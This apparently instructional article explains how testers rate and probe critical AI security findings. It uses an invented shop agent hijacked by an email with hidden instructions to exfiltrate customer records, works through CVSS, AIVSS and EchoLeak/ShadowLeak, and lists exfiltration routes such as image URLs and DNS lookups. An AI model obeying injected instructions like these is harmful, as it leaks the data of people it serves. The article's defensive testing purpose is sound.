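# Critical AI security findings: personal data leaks, hijacked tools and illegal content

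## What makes an AI security finding critical

A critical finding in AI security is a weakness in an AI model, or in a product that runs on one, that testers judge serious enough to repair before the product goes into use. "Finding" is an auditor's term for a weakness that a tester has demonstrated in a particular system. A worry that a chatbot might give out home addresses becomes a finding only when a tester has evidence, such as a saved conversation in which the chatbot gave out a stranger's address.

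Security teams sort findings into severity tiers based on how bad the result of an attack would be. The usual tiers are low, medium, high and critical, though labels vary. Microsoft and Red Hat, for example, use "moderate" for medium and "important" for high. In AI systems, the findings that most often reach the critical tier are leaks of personal data (information that identifies a person or could be linked to one), hijacked tools that act on the outside world, and the generation of illegal content. No single standard defines the critical tier, so working out what belongs in it requires comparing vendors' scales, scoring systems, the law, and the rules of bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. These sources differ most on illegal content.

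### Agents, tools and an invented shop

A plain chatbot only returns text. An agent is an AI model that can also act through tools, which are functions it can call, for example to send an email, query a database or make a payment. The model writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries it out. This may cause an external effect, which is a change outside the conversation, such as a sent message, a deleted file or a transfer of money.

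The example used throughout is an invented online shop with a support agent that reads every email sent to the support address. The agent can query 200,000 customer records, send email, delete files and pay refunds. A human support clerk might well have the same powers. The shop wants the agent mainly to tell people where their parcels are.

A stranger emails the shop's support address to complain about a late delivery. The email also contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to look up every customer and send the list to an outside address. The agent reads the email as part of its job, without any employee opening it. If it follows the hidden instruction, it sends the customer list to the outside address. Security people call this exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system to someone who has no right to it.

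The method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker changes what the model does by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email or a web page. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, whose own prompt gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. With an indirect injection, the attacker may never touch the system, and the harm falls on the people who own it or whose data it holds. People use these terms inconsistently. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* gives an example in which someone types into the chat that the model is now in debug mode and must reveal its hidden rules and any sensitive information it can reach. The centre calls this "direct" prompt injection, but other people would call it a jailbreak.

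### Why a model obeys a stranger's email

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Engineers fixed SQL injection with the parameterised query, which passes the surname to the database so that it can never be treated as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that it is dangerous to expect a similar fix for prompt injection.

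His reason is how language models work. A database processes commands and data differently. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a single run of text, which includes both the shop's standing instructions and the stranger's email. Developers can train a model to give more weight to the instructions, or put markers around the email to show that it is only data. In David C's view, these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview.

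He proposes replacing the SQL comparison with an older idea, the "confused deputy", which is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that they can reduce the risk and limit the damage but not remove the problem. A practical rule for anyone assessing an agent is therefore to assume that the attacker controls the agent's tools directly and ask what the worst outcome would be. For the shop, that means asking what a stranger could do with the customer database, an outgoing mailbox, the file store and the refund button.

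David C hedges the prediction, writing that attacks "may never be totally mitigated", and models have improved since he made it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This does little to weaken his argument, which is about whether the failure rate can reach zero. It does affect how often an attack will work, which security teams consider separately from how much harm the attack would do.

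### Severity, likelihood and priority

Severity is how bad the result is if an attack succeeds. Likelihood is how often that will happen, which depends on the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their goal) and on how many people try. Priority is the order in which a team fixes problems. It depends on severity, likelihood and other factors, such as how long each repair takes.

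Suppose the hidden instruction in the stranger's email works only once in a hundred tries. An attacker can send more emails at almost no cost, and if each try is independent, a hundred emails give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Moving the shop to a more robust model would lower the likelihood but not the severity, because the agent's tool could still reach the same 200,000 records. Restricting the agent to the record of the customer who wrote in would lower the severity. If instead any customer could reliably get the agent to answer them in rude verse, the likelihood would be close to certain, but hardly anyone would rank the finding above low.

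Priority can differ from both. If the shop can cap refunds in an afternoon but needs a month to rebuild the agent's access to the database, it may sensibly cap refunds first, even if it thinks the database finding is worse.

Red Hat's policy is to keep severity separate from current threat, so its rating for a flaw does not change when somebody publishes a working attack. But its ratings still partly reflect likelihood, because it reserves its critical tier for flaws that attackers could "easily" exploit. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation when it sets a severity. A team that multiplies either company's severity rating by likelihood to get a priority will therefore count ease of attack twice.

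### What puts a finding in the top tier

Five questions do most of the work, and vendors' published scales cover only some of them.

The severity of a finding depends partly on whose data or property the attack reaches. A customer who tricks the shop's agent into showing him his own order history gains nothing he could not have had by asking, but it is a finding if the agent shows him another customer's. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) placed manipulated responses that only the attacker sees out of scope, and gave higher severity to responses that other users see or that feed into decisions about them. Microsoft's current scale and Red Hat's both refer to other users' data and to privileged actions on another user's behalf. A false refund fits that wording awkwardly, because the money belongs to the shop, not another user. Most testers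 would probably still call unlimited false refunds critical, relying more on the intent of the scale than on its wording.

The two scales closely agree on how the victim's involvement affects severity. An attack that needs no action by the victim beyond normal use of the system, known as a zero-click attack, can be critical. If the same attack needs the victim to click on something, it drops one tier. The stranger's email to the shop is zero-click because the agent opens incoming email by itself. An attack that worked only after an employee followed a link in the agent's draft reply would rank lower, and each click required would give somebody another chance to notice the attack.

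Neither scale measures how many people a finding affects. An attack that exposes one other customer's address and an attack that exposes all 200,000 can fall in the same tier, although no shop owner would consider them equally serious. Testers therefore have to include the number in the finding themselves. It is worth establishing accurately, because "the agent can query the database" doesn't specify whether one email yields one record or the whole table.

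The scales also don't account for whether the harm can be undone, and Red Hat lists reading, modifying and deleting other users' data side by side. In the shop, some harms are easier to reverse than others. Staff can restore a deleted file if they kept a backup, and they may be able to recover a refund if they notice it quickly, but they can't take back an email that sent the customer list to a stranger. For this shop, the outgoing mailbox is arguably more dangerous than the deletion and payment tools.

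A finding can also be critical because the output itself is illegal, even if it affects no one's account or data. Sexual images of children are the clearest example, since making them is a crime in many countries regardless of who asks for them or sees them. A person who jailbreaks a model to obtain such images is often the only one who sees them, so a test for harm to other users can miss the crime entirely. Microsoft and Red Hat both leave content out of their severity tiers, so a team that rates an illegal output as critical is relying on the law or its own policy. "Illegal" is also narrower than "harmful", the word most vendors use. Microsoft's list of content problems, for example, includes both child abuse material and profanity, which is mostly legal.

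### The list and the release rule are conventions

Among published lists, the closest matches to the three kinds come from companies that sell or publish testing software. Dreadnode's *Goal Categories*, part of the manual for one such product, rates tool misuse, the extraction of personal information and the generation of harmful content as critical. It also rates several others critical, including disclosure of the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), which Microsoft does not count as a vulnerability at all. Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring*, from another testing tool's manual, gives critical impact to data exfiltration and harmful content but only high impact to prompt injection and jailbreaking. Promptfoo's paying customers can change these settings. The two manuals show what practitioners treat as the worst outcomes, but they have no authority beyond the products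 they describe.

Promptfoo's split also shows that the list itself mixes methods of attack, such as prompt injection, with results, such as data leaks. The stranger's email to the shop is an injection that hijacks a tool to leak personal data, so it belongs to two of the three kinds. Filing it as two findings will make the shop look worse than filing it as one, although the weakness is the same. It seems better to rate the attack once, by the worst result the tester demonstrated.

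The critical tier comes with a rule, "fix before deployment". A critical finding holds up the release until the team has repaired the weakness and checked the repair, or until a named person has accepted the risk on record. This rule is also a convention, and Microsoft's and Red Hat's scales don't include it. Microsoft uses its scale to triage the flaws that people report to it, and Red Hat offers its ratings as a guide to which updates matter most, so on both scales "critical" mainly indicates how urgent a repair is. Teams that test before release have adopted the word and added the stricter rule, which makes sense because no customer is exposed yet. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's AI systems to test them, looks for weaknesses before the systems reach production. One of the most serious faults it keeps finding is software that runs code written by a model, which can let an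 attacker run their own commands on the machine.

It is less obvious what counts as a fix for a model than for a database. If David C is right, no repair to the model will stop every injection. He concludes that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. For the shop, that might mean removing the agent's access to the refund tool.

### "Critical" as a level of capability

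The large AI developers use "critical" to mean something else. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tests its new models for dangerous abilities and sorts the results into levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new pathways. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

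A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had placed at this level. In one assessment, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI released the model two days after the announcement, with added safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

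Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a similar notion, the Critical Capability Level, at which a model without countermeasures may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google defines these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, and for AI research carried out by AI. When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, Google may consider whether other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. Security findings are not rated this way, so a leak at one shop is just as severe if another shop has the same leak.

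A capability level describes what a model can do when it works as intended, while a finding describes a way a system fails. A weak, cheap model in the shop's support agent could produce a critical finding on its first day without being close to a Critical capability. The two senses of "critical" overlap when a jailbreak gets past the safeguards on a very capable model. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The severity of each successful jailbreak depends on what the model then outputs. As of September 2026, the industry had no agreed way to grade that severity, and OpenAI was still working with other companies to define a common rating system for jailbreaks.

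## Scoring a finding on the severity scales

The quickest way to rate the stranger's email is to compare it with a written rule. It is critical on both Microsoft's and Red Hat's scales because it steals other customers' records without anyone clicking on anything. It would drop to important if an employee had to click. Two testers who agree on the facts will probably agree on the tier.

The rules give less help when the data comes out of the model itself. Suppose the shop had trained its model on old support emails, and a customer got it to recite a stranger's address. Microsoft rates the reconstruction of confidential training records as important, and an attack that only confirms that a record was in the training data as moderate. Neither rating depends on clicks, so this kind of leak never reaches the critical tier. (The theft of a confidential model does reach it, so on Microsoft's scale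 a copied model outranks a memorised home address.)

Red Hat rates flaws that let attackers steal other users' data "from the model" even lower, as moderate. That fits poorly with its critical tier, which covers reading other users' data, and Red Hat does not explain how to tell the two apart. A tester who sees a stranger's address in a reply therefore has to find out whether it came from the model's training or from a lookup, although the difference would matter little to the stranger.

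### How CVSS 3.1 turns choices into a number

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The public scores for the real AI flaws discussed below use version 3.1, although FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, has since published version 4.0. Under version 3.1, the scorer makes eight choices, seven of which carry a fixed weight.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Values and weights |
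|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 for low and high if scope is changed) |
| User interaction | Whether somebody other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
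| Scope | Whether the attack reaches resources outside the authority of the weak component | Unchanged or changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (three metrics) | How much the attack harms each | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Confidentiality is about who can see data, integrity is about whether anyone can change data or forge actions without permission, and availability is about whether people can still use the system.

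NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula. NIST is the US standards agency, and it also runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which publishes scores of its own. The formula has two parts. One combines the three kinds of harm into a single figure, here called B, and the other measures how easy the attack is:

B = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

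If scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × B, and the score is impact plus exploitability. If scope is changed, the impact is 7.52 × (B − 0.029) − 3.25 × (B − 0.02)¹⁵, and the scorer multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08. In both cases, the scorer caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If the impact is zero or less, the score is zero.

The stranger's email arrives over the network, and the attack faces no special obstacles and requires no account or click. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. Suppose the scorer rates the effect on confidentiality as high, because the customer list gets out, and the effect on integrity as low, because the agent sends an email the shop didn't want. B is then 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, or 0.6568. With scope changed, the impact is 4.72. Adding the exploitability gives 8.60, and multiplying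 by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

CVSS scores are less exact than they look. As NIST (2022) noted, nobody had ground truth to base CVSS measurements on, so the CVSS maintainers rely on their own expert opinion to set the equations. The cutoff between 8.9 (high) and 9.0 (critical) is also a convention.

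### The shop's agent under CVSS 3.1

The same email could carry other instructions. The table gives the score for each result, assuming network access, low complexity and no privileges in every case. "One click" means an employee has to do something, such as follow a link, before the attack works.

| What the agent does | Confidentiality / integrity / availability | Scope changed, no click | Scope changed, one click | Scope unchanged, no click | Scope unchanged, one click |
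|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends out the customer list | High / low / none | 9.3 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Deletes the shop's files | None / high / high | 10.0 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Pays a false refund | None / high / none | 8.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Produces illegal content | None / none / none | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For the leak, CVSS with scope changed agrees with the written rules that the finding is critical without a click and high with one. For file deletion, Microsoft and Red Hat would lower the rating to important if an employee had to click, but CVSS would still score it 9.3, which is critical, because deletion harms both integrity and availability.

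The false refund never becomes critical, whatever the sum, because CVSS has no metric for money. Any attack that harms only one of the three properties (confidentiality, integrity and availability) cannot score above 8.6, even if it is as easy as possible and scope is changed. A theft of all 200,000 customer records that affected only confidentiality would also score 8.6.

CVSS offers a partial remedy: its environmental metrics let an organisation adjust a score to its own situation, though few teams seem to use them. If the shop rates the integrity of its payment system as highly important, the integrity weight rises by half, and the refund finding scores 10.0 with scope changed and 9.3 with scope unchanged. The adjustment is blunt, since it applies equally to a false refund of £5 and one of £50,000, but it lets the shop record a judgement that the base score leaves out.

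Illegal content scores zero because of the rule about zero impact. If a user jailbreaks the agent and obtains a sexual image of a child, no customer's data leaks, no record changes and the shop's systems keep running. Some scorers would count the jailbreak itself as a loss of the model's integrity. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, takes this view. It gives jailbreaks a high effect on integrity and low effects on confidentiality and availability, and many of its jailbreak entries score 7.6. The same jailbreak can therefore score 0.0 or 7.6, depending on whether the scorer thinks CVSS covers a model's failure to follow its developer's rules. Neither score depends on what the model produced, so a jailbreak that produces a rude poem would get the same 7.6 as one that produces illegal content.

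### The choices that move a score

Different scorers can give the same flaw different scores. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212* (2025) describes EchoLeak, a zero-click flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let instructions hidden in an email draw out sensitive data. The flaw's record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, holds two CVSS 3.1 scores. Microsoft gave it 9.3, with the same eight choices as the shop's leak above, while NVD gave it 7.5. The two agreed on how easy the attack was and on the high loss of confidentiality, but NVD left scope unchanged and saw no effect on integrity.

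Both of Microsoft's choices were needed to reach a critical score. Changed scope alone would have raised NVD's 7.5 to 8.6, and a low effect on integrity alone would have raised it to 8.2. Rating a leak of this kind as critical under CVSS 3.1 therefore depends on two arguable judgements.

Scope is the harder of the two. One argument for scoring it as changed is that the vulnerable component is the model, while the customer database is a separate system with its own access rules. The opposing argument is that the shop gave the agent permission to read every record, so the attack misused the agent's authority without exceeding it. Changed scope seems the better reading for refunds, since the money moves through a payment provider's system that the shop does not run. It is also defensible for the database if the warehouse and the accounts department use the same records. If only the agent used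 the database, unchanged would be more natural. The first argument applies to almost any agent with tools, so if scorers always accepted it, scope would no longer distinguish one finding from another.

Scope depends on whether an authorisation boundary is crossed, so the number of victims is not a reason to choose changed scope. In *Narratives Mislead*, a study of how language models score bug reports, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) stress that the extent of the damage does not affect scope. They found that models often confuse the extent of the damage with the crossing of a boundary.

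Attack complexity matters as much, and prompt injection doesn't fit it well. An injection that works once in a hundred emails depends on something the attacker doesn't control, which suggests high complexity, and that rating alone lowers the leak's score for the shop from 9.3 to 7.5. Low complexity still seems right when retrying is easy, as it is with email, and nobody notices the failures. If the shop blocked a sender after three suspicious emails, a high rating would be easier to defend.

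The amount of data exposed affects the score only through the choice between high and low confidentiality impact. If the shop restricts the agent to one customer's record at a time, a scorer could reasonably rate the loss as low, which reduces the zero-click leak's score from 9.3 to 7.2. Exposing a single record can still count as high impact if it does serious direct harm, as revealing a hidden address might for someone fleeing a violent partner.

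Even one company can score similar-looking flaws differently. In August 2025 Microsoft disclosed another Copilot leak, which STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) lists with a CVSS score of 7.5 and scope unchanged. In October it disclosed a further one, which STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists at 9.3 with scope changed. Neither flaw needed privileges or user interaction, and both had a high effect on confidentiality. The public entries give too little detail to tell whether the flaws really differed in scope. Microsoft labelled both critical, but a customer who sorted by CVSS score would have put the August leak a tier lower.

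The October entry also has a "temporal" score of 8.1. Temporal metrics lower the base score when, for example, an official fix exists or nobody has published working attack code. They help customers decide how fast to install an update. If a team uses them before release, a finding could lose its critical label for reasons unrelated to the harm, so the base score is safer at that stage.

### What CVSS 4.0 changes

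Version 4.0 drops the scope metric. Scorers now rate the harm to the vulnerable system separately from the harm to "subsequent" systems, with three metrics for each, as the security non-profit OWASP explains in its guide to scoring agents. For the shop, the agent's own software would be the vulnerable system and the payment provider a subsequent one. This is an improvement because readers can see where the scorer thinks the damage falls. Scorers must still decide whether the customer database belongs to the vulnerable system, but a mistake there no longer changes the entire formula.

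Version 4.0 also adds a middle value for user interaction, which can now be none, passive (the victim only uses the system normally) or active. Passive fits an assistant that reads a poisoned email only when its user asks an unrelated question. The shop's agent reads its mail unprompted, so its value would still be none.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* sets the threat and environmental metrics to the worst case by default, so a scorer who knows nothing about current attacks does not lower the score by leaving them blank. One of its supplemental metrics records whether a system recovers its services after an attack. This would help to describe the deleted files, but supplemental metrics do not change the score. Illegal content that harms none of the six listed properties still scores 0.0.

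The new version sorts combinations of values into groups that experts have ranked, so scorers need a calculator instead of a simple formula they can work through by hand. A zero-click leak with a high loss of confidentiality and no other harm scores 8.7, which is rated high.

### AIVSS and the extra risk of an agent

OWASP built its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on the idea that an agent makes an ordinary flaw worse. Its example is a SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. The current version dates from March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

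The calculation starts from a CVSS 4.0 score (OWASP rules out 3.1 scores as input) and fills part of the gap between that score and 10:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of the scores for ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown that it works, and 0.50 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The right-hand column below shows the factors for the shop's agent, assuming its logs are patchy and it has no memory between emails.

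| Factor | What earns a full point | Shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It acts in live systems without human approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools, such as databases | 1.0 |
| Language | Plain-language text directly drives its tool use | 1.0 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies widely, with weak guards | 1.0 |
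| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Its memory lasts across sessions | 0.0 |
| Identity | It can take on different roles while running | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent | It works within a complex group of agents | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | It can alter its own tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0.0 |

The sum is 5.0. For the leak that scores 8.7 under CVSS 4.0, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 0.63, and the result is 9.3. AIVSS raises the shop's finding from high to critical, the same rating it received under the written rules.

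Two of OWASP's worked examples show how much the uplift can vary. In one, an attacker uses an agent with code-generation tools to infect a company's internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9.0, so the uplift is only 0.52 and the final score is 9.9. In the other, an attacker slowly shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factor sum is 6.5, which gives an uplift of 4.98 and a final score of 7.1. When the uplift is much bigger than the original score, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw. This is good advice, and the breakdown by factor may be the most useful part of the system.

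AIVSS has serious weaknesses as a way of deciding what is critical. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, three are critical under CVSS alone. After the AIVSS uplift, seven are critical and the other three are high, including the one that CVSS rated low. OWASP chose those scenarios to illustrate serious risks, so scores for everyday findings would vary more. But a finding with a high CVSS score needs only a small uplift to become critical. A score of 8.7 reaches the critical threshold of 9.0 with a factor sum of just 2.0, and any agent that acts without approval and takes plain-language instructions already has that sum.

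The mitigation factor has the opposite effect. No score can exceed 10 before it applies, so 0.83 caps the result at 8.3 and 0.67 caps it at 6.7. Claiming partial mitigation therefore always removes the critical label. The claim is easy to make, because OWASP's definition of partial mitigation includes defences that are incomplete or that nobody has tested against realistic attacks. The shop could tell the agent in its instructions to ignore commands in emails, call that a partial mitigation, and lower its leak's score from 9.3 to 7.7 without checking whether the instruction works. OWASP calls the 0.67 floor provisional. It also tells assessors to assume weak mitigation unless they can demonstrate otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with its definition of partial mitigation.

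Small judgements about the factors can also change the tier. In the case that rises from 2.1 to 7.1, OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goals. But OWASP's rubric gives only half a point to an agent that can change only its prompts or configuration. Half a point would lower the final score to 6.7, which is in the medium tier. The starting score is also questionable, because OWASP counts the attacker's own conversation with the assistant as user interaction, while that metric in CVSS covers only people other than the attacker.

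AIVSS also lacks the CVSS rule that a finding with no impact scores zero. If the shop's tester entered either illegal content or rude verse at 0.0, the formula would return 4.9, based entirely on facts about the agent.

### How far the scales disagree

Moia and colleagues scored the same threats with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's Risk Rating, an older method that is separate from AIVSS. They rated six threats critical under the Risk Rating and none under CVSS. Where the labels differed, the Risk Rating's was usually higher.

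Much of the gap arises because the Risk Rating counts the attacker's estimated skill and motive but not whether a victim has to act, while CVSS does the reverse. For all six disputed threats, the reviewers had recorded high attack complexity and a need for user interaction, which together cap a CVSS 3.1 score at 8.3 even if the attack does the maximum damage. The result shows that CVSS scores attacks much lower when they are difficult or need a victim's help. CVSS can still rate an AI attack critical, as the shop's 9.3 shows. The scores are also the reviewers' own readings of invented scenarios, and the reviewers describe the scores as references, not exact measurements.

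Their comparison also showed an oddity in the Risk Rating, which can give a higher label to a threat whose likelihood and impact have a smaller product. The method sorts each of the two scores into a band and assigns a label based on the pair of bands. A threat that scored 5.8 on both got a medium label, while one with a likelihood of 6.5 and an impact of 3.8 got a high label.

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) compares CVSS 4.0 with its own score, SARS, for "skills", the add-on packages that give agents new abilities. SARS rates five things from 0 to 3: how easily text can redirect the skill, how sensitive its data is, whether its actions can be undone, how far harm spreads, and how much worse it gets in combination with other skills. Skills whose main problem was data exposure averaged 1.84 under CVSS, which is low, yet the language model that judged them called them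 suspicious. The paper describes such cases as low under CVSS and high under SARS. Putting the average ratings for these skills into the SARS formula gives about 5.1, which is medium, so the two scores do differ, but by less than the paper's description suggests.

On the researchers' public leaderboard, 8 of 1,299 evaluations were critical under SARS, compared with 24 under CVSS. So a score designed for agents does not have to inflate severity, although AIVSS appears to. This evidence is limited because a language model chose the values for both scores after reading each skill's files, without running anything. Average CVSS scores ranged from 0.52 with one judging model to 3.35 with another, though the models did not all assess the same number of skills.

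Feng and colleagues give more reason to distrust automated scoring. They had eight language models score 240 bug bounty reports for which the vendor and researcher had already agreed on a CVSS score. The best prompting method got the severity level right for 49.6 percent of the reports, compared with 39.2 percent for always answering "medium". Every method scored at least 45 percent of the reports too high. The models tended to treat a flaw's possible consequences as if the tester had demonstrated them, and to assume the worst case when facts were missing.

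The eight models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old. But in a smaller follow-up, a newer model also scored a report as if it described an account takeover, which the report never claimed. The score fell from 6.1 to 4.2 when the researchers rearranged the text to separate claims from observed effects. People also disagreed about severity, as the two published labels differed for three of the four reports in the follow-up.

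Another complaint is that CVSS 3.1 gives too many AI attacks similar scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, report that earlier researchers found too little variation in the scores when they rated attacks on language models in isolation. Nagaraja and Bahsi propose scoring the whole route from the attacker's entry point to the final harm. For the shop, that means scoring the email, the database query and the outgoing message together, because what the stranger could do with an injection depends largely on the tools it can reach.

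### Which scale to use

A written rule is the best starting point for deciding whether a finding should delay a release. It is quick, and people outside the security team can check it. The shop should extend the Microsoft and Red Hat wording to cover its own money and files, and set its own threshold for refunds, since none of these scales provides one. It should also decide in advance how to treat personal data that the model has memorised.

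CVSS is worth the extra work when the finding will leave the team, for example in a report to a supplier or a public database. The team should give all eight choices along with the score, so that a reader who disagrees about scope can recompute it. When scope is in doubt, it is sensible to calculate the score both ways. If one score is critical and the other is not, as with the shop's leak, the written rule should decide. A team that scores many findings should write down its convention for scope and keep to it, or its scores will not be comparable. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, warns in *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* that CVSS measures severity and should not be the only tool for assessing risk.

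AIVSS is better for comparing agent designs than for setting the tier. The factor table shows which of an agent's powers add most to the risk, and the shop could use it to argue for human approval of refunds. A team that reports AIVSS scores should leave the mitigation factor at 1.00 until it has tested the defence, and should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal, as OWASP recommends. It also should not average scores across findings, because the gaps between scores have no fixed meaning.

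Illegal content needs a separate rule based on the law and company policy. It should not get a CVSS or AIVSS score, because a 0.0 would put the worst finding at the bottom of a spreadsheet sorted by severity.

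## Testing for leaks of personal data

The CVSS score of 9.3 for the shop's leak is based on the assumption that a stranger's email can make the agent send out the customer list. Testers have to find out whether it can, and they can start by checking the agent's design for the three conditions this kind of leak needs: the agent reads material that outsiders can write, it can reach private data, and it has a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If any one of the conditions is missing, the attack fails.

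A customer may also get someone else's data by asking for it. The customer is then the outsider and the agent's reply carries the data out, so almost any chatbot connected to a customer database meets all three conditions. It makes sense to try this first, with two test accounts, because it takes minutes and needs no hidden instructions.

### Mapping the shop's agent

Outsiders' text can get in through the shop's own database as well as the support mailbox. Customers type their names and delivery notes, and couriers add tracking updates. An instruction in a delivery note could sit in the database for months until the agent looks up that order. The tester should therefore ask who could have written each piece of text the agent reads, which matters much more than where the shop stores it.

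The private data includes the 200,000 customer records, old emails, the file store and anything already in the conversation. The tester should list everything the agent's account can open, even if the agent's instructions limit it to the current customer's order.

The ways out are the hardest part to list, because several of them don't look like sending anything.

| Route | How the data leaves | What to check |
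|---|---|---|
| Message | The agent emails the data to someone | Whether it can write to any address or only to the customer's |
| Link | The agent puts the data in a web address, and somebody clicks on it | Whether links to outside sites survive in its replies and drafts |
| Image | The data is in the address of an image, which the reader's software fetches by itself | Whether replies and drafts load images from outside |
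| Lookup | The agent's software opens a web page, or looks up a domain name, with the data in its address | Which outside servers the software contacts |
| File | The agent saves a document containing such an address, and another program fetches it later | What other programs do with new files |
| Code | The agent writes and runs a program that connects to an outside server | Whether the place where the code runs is really cut off from the network |

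Web addresses can carry data because whoever runs a site can see the full address that a visitor's software requested. If the address of an image ends in a customer's surname, the site's owner learns the surname even if there is no image. Domain names can also carry data. Before software connects to a site, it looks up the site's location through a name server, and an attacker who runs the name server for a domain can read the names being looked up even if no page loads.

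The shop's agent can't create files or run code, so the last two rows don't apply to it yet. They would if the shop later let it produce invoices.

A tester can check most of these routes without fooling the model. The rule is to assume that the attacker already controls the agent, so the tester writes a reply by hand that includes an image address on a server the tester owns. The tester then runs the reply through the shop's software and opens it as an employee would. If the server receives a request, the route is open. This test gives much the same result every time, whereas tests of the model itself need repeated trials. After that, the tester can send real emails to see whether the model will use an open route.

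### Marker records

Testers plant marker records to show that private data has left the system. These are fake entries that nobody could guess and that exist nowhere else. In the shop, a marker might be a customer with a nonsense surname, an invented street and an email address at a domain the shop owns. If that surname arrives at the tester's server, it must have come from where the tester planted it. Real-looking data is weaker evidence, because language models also make up plausible names and addresses.

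Each data store needs its own marker, so that the tester can tell whether a leak came from the customer table, the old emails or the file store. It also helps to put different markers at the beginning, middle and end of the customer table. If only the first one leaks, the agent probably fetched one page of results and not the whole table.

Using fake records also means that a successful test harms nobody. If the tester used real customers' records and the attack worked, the test would send their data to an outside server, so it's best to run the whole test on a copy of the system filled with invented customers.

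A model may shorten, translate or encode what it sends, so searching the output for the exact surname can miss a leak. Testers should also search for common encodings and manually inspect any outgoing request they can't explain.

Testers should monitor the server where leaked data would arrive, as well as the company's own logs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included that data. The request came from the service's own servers, so a tester who watched only the user's browser and the company's monitoring might have missed the leak.

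### EchoLeak, stage by stage

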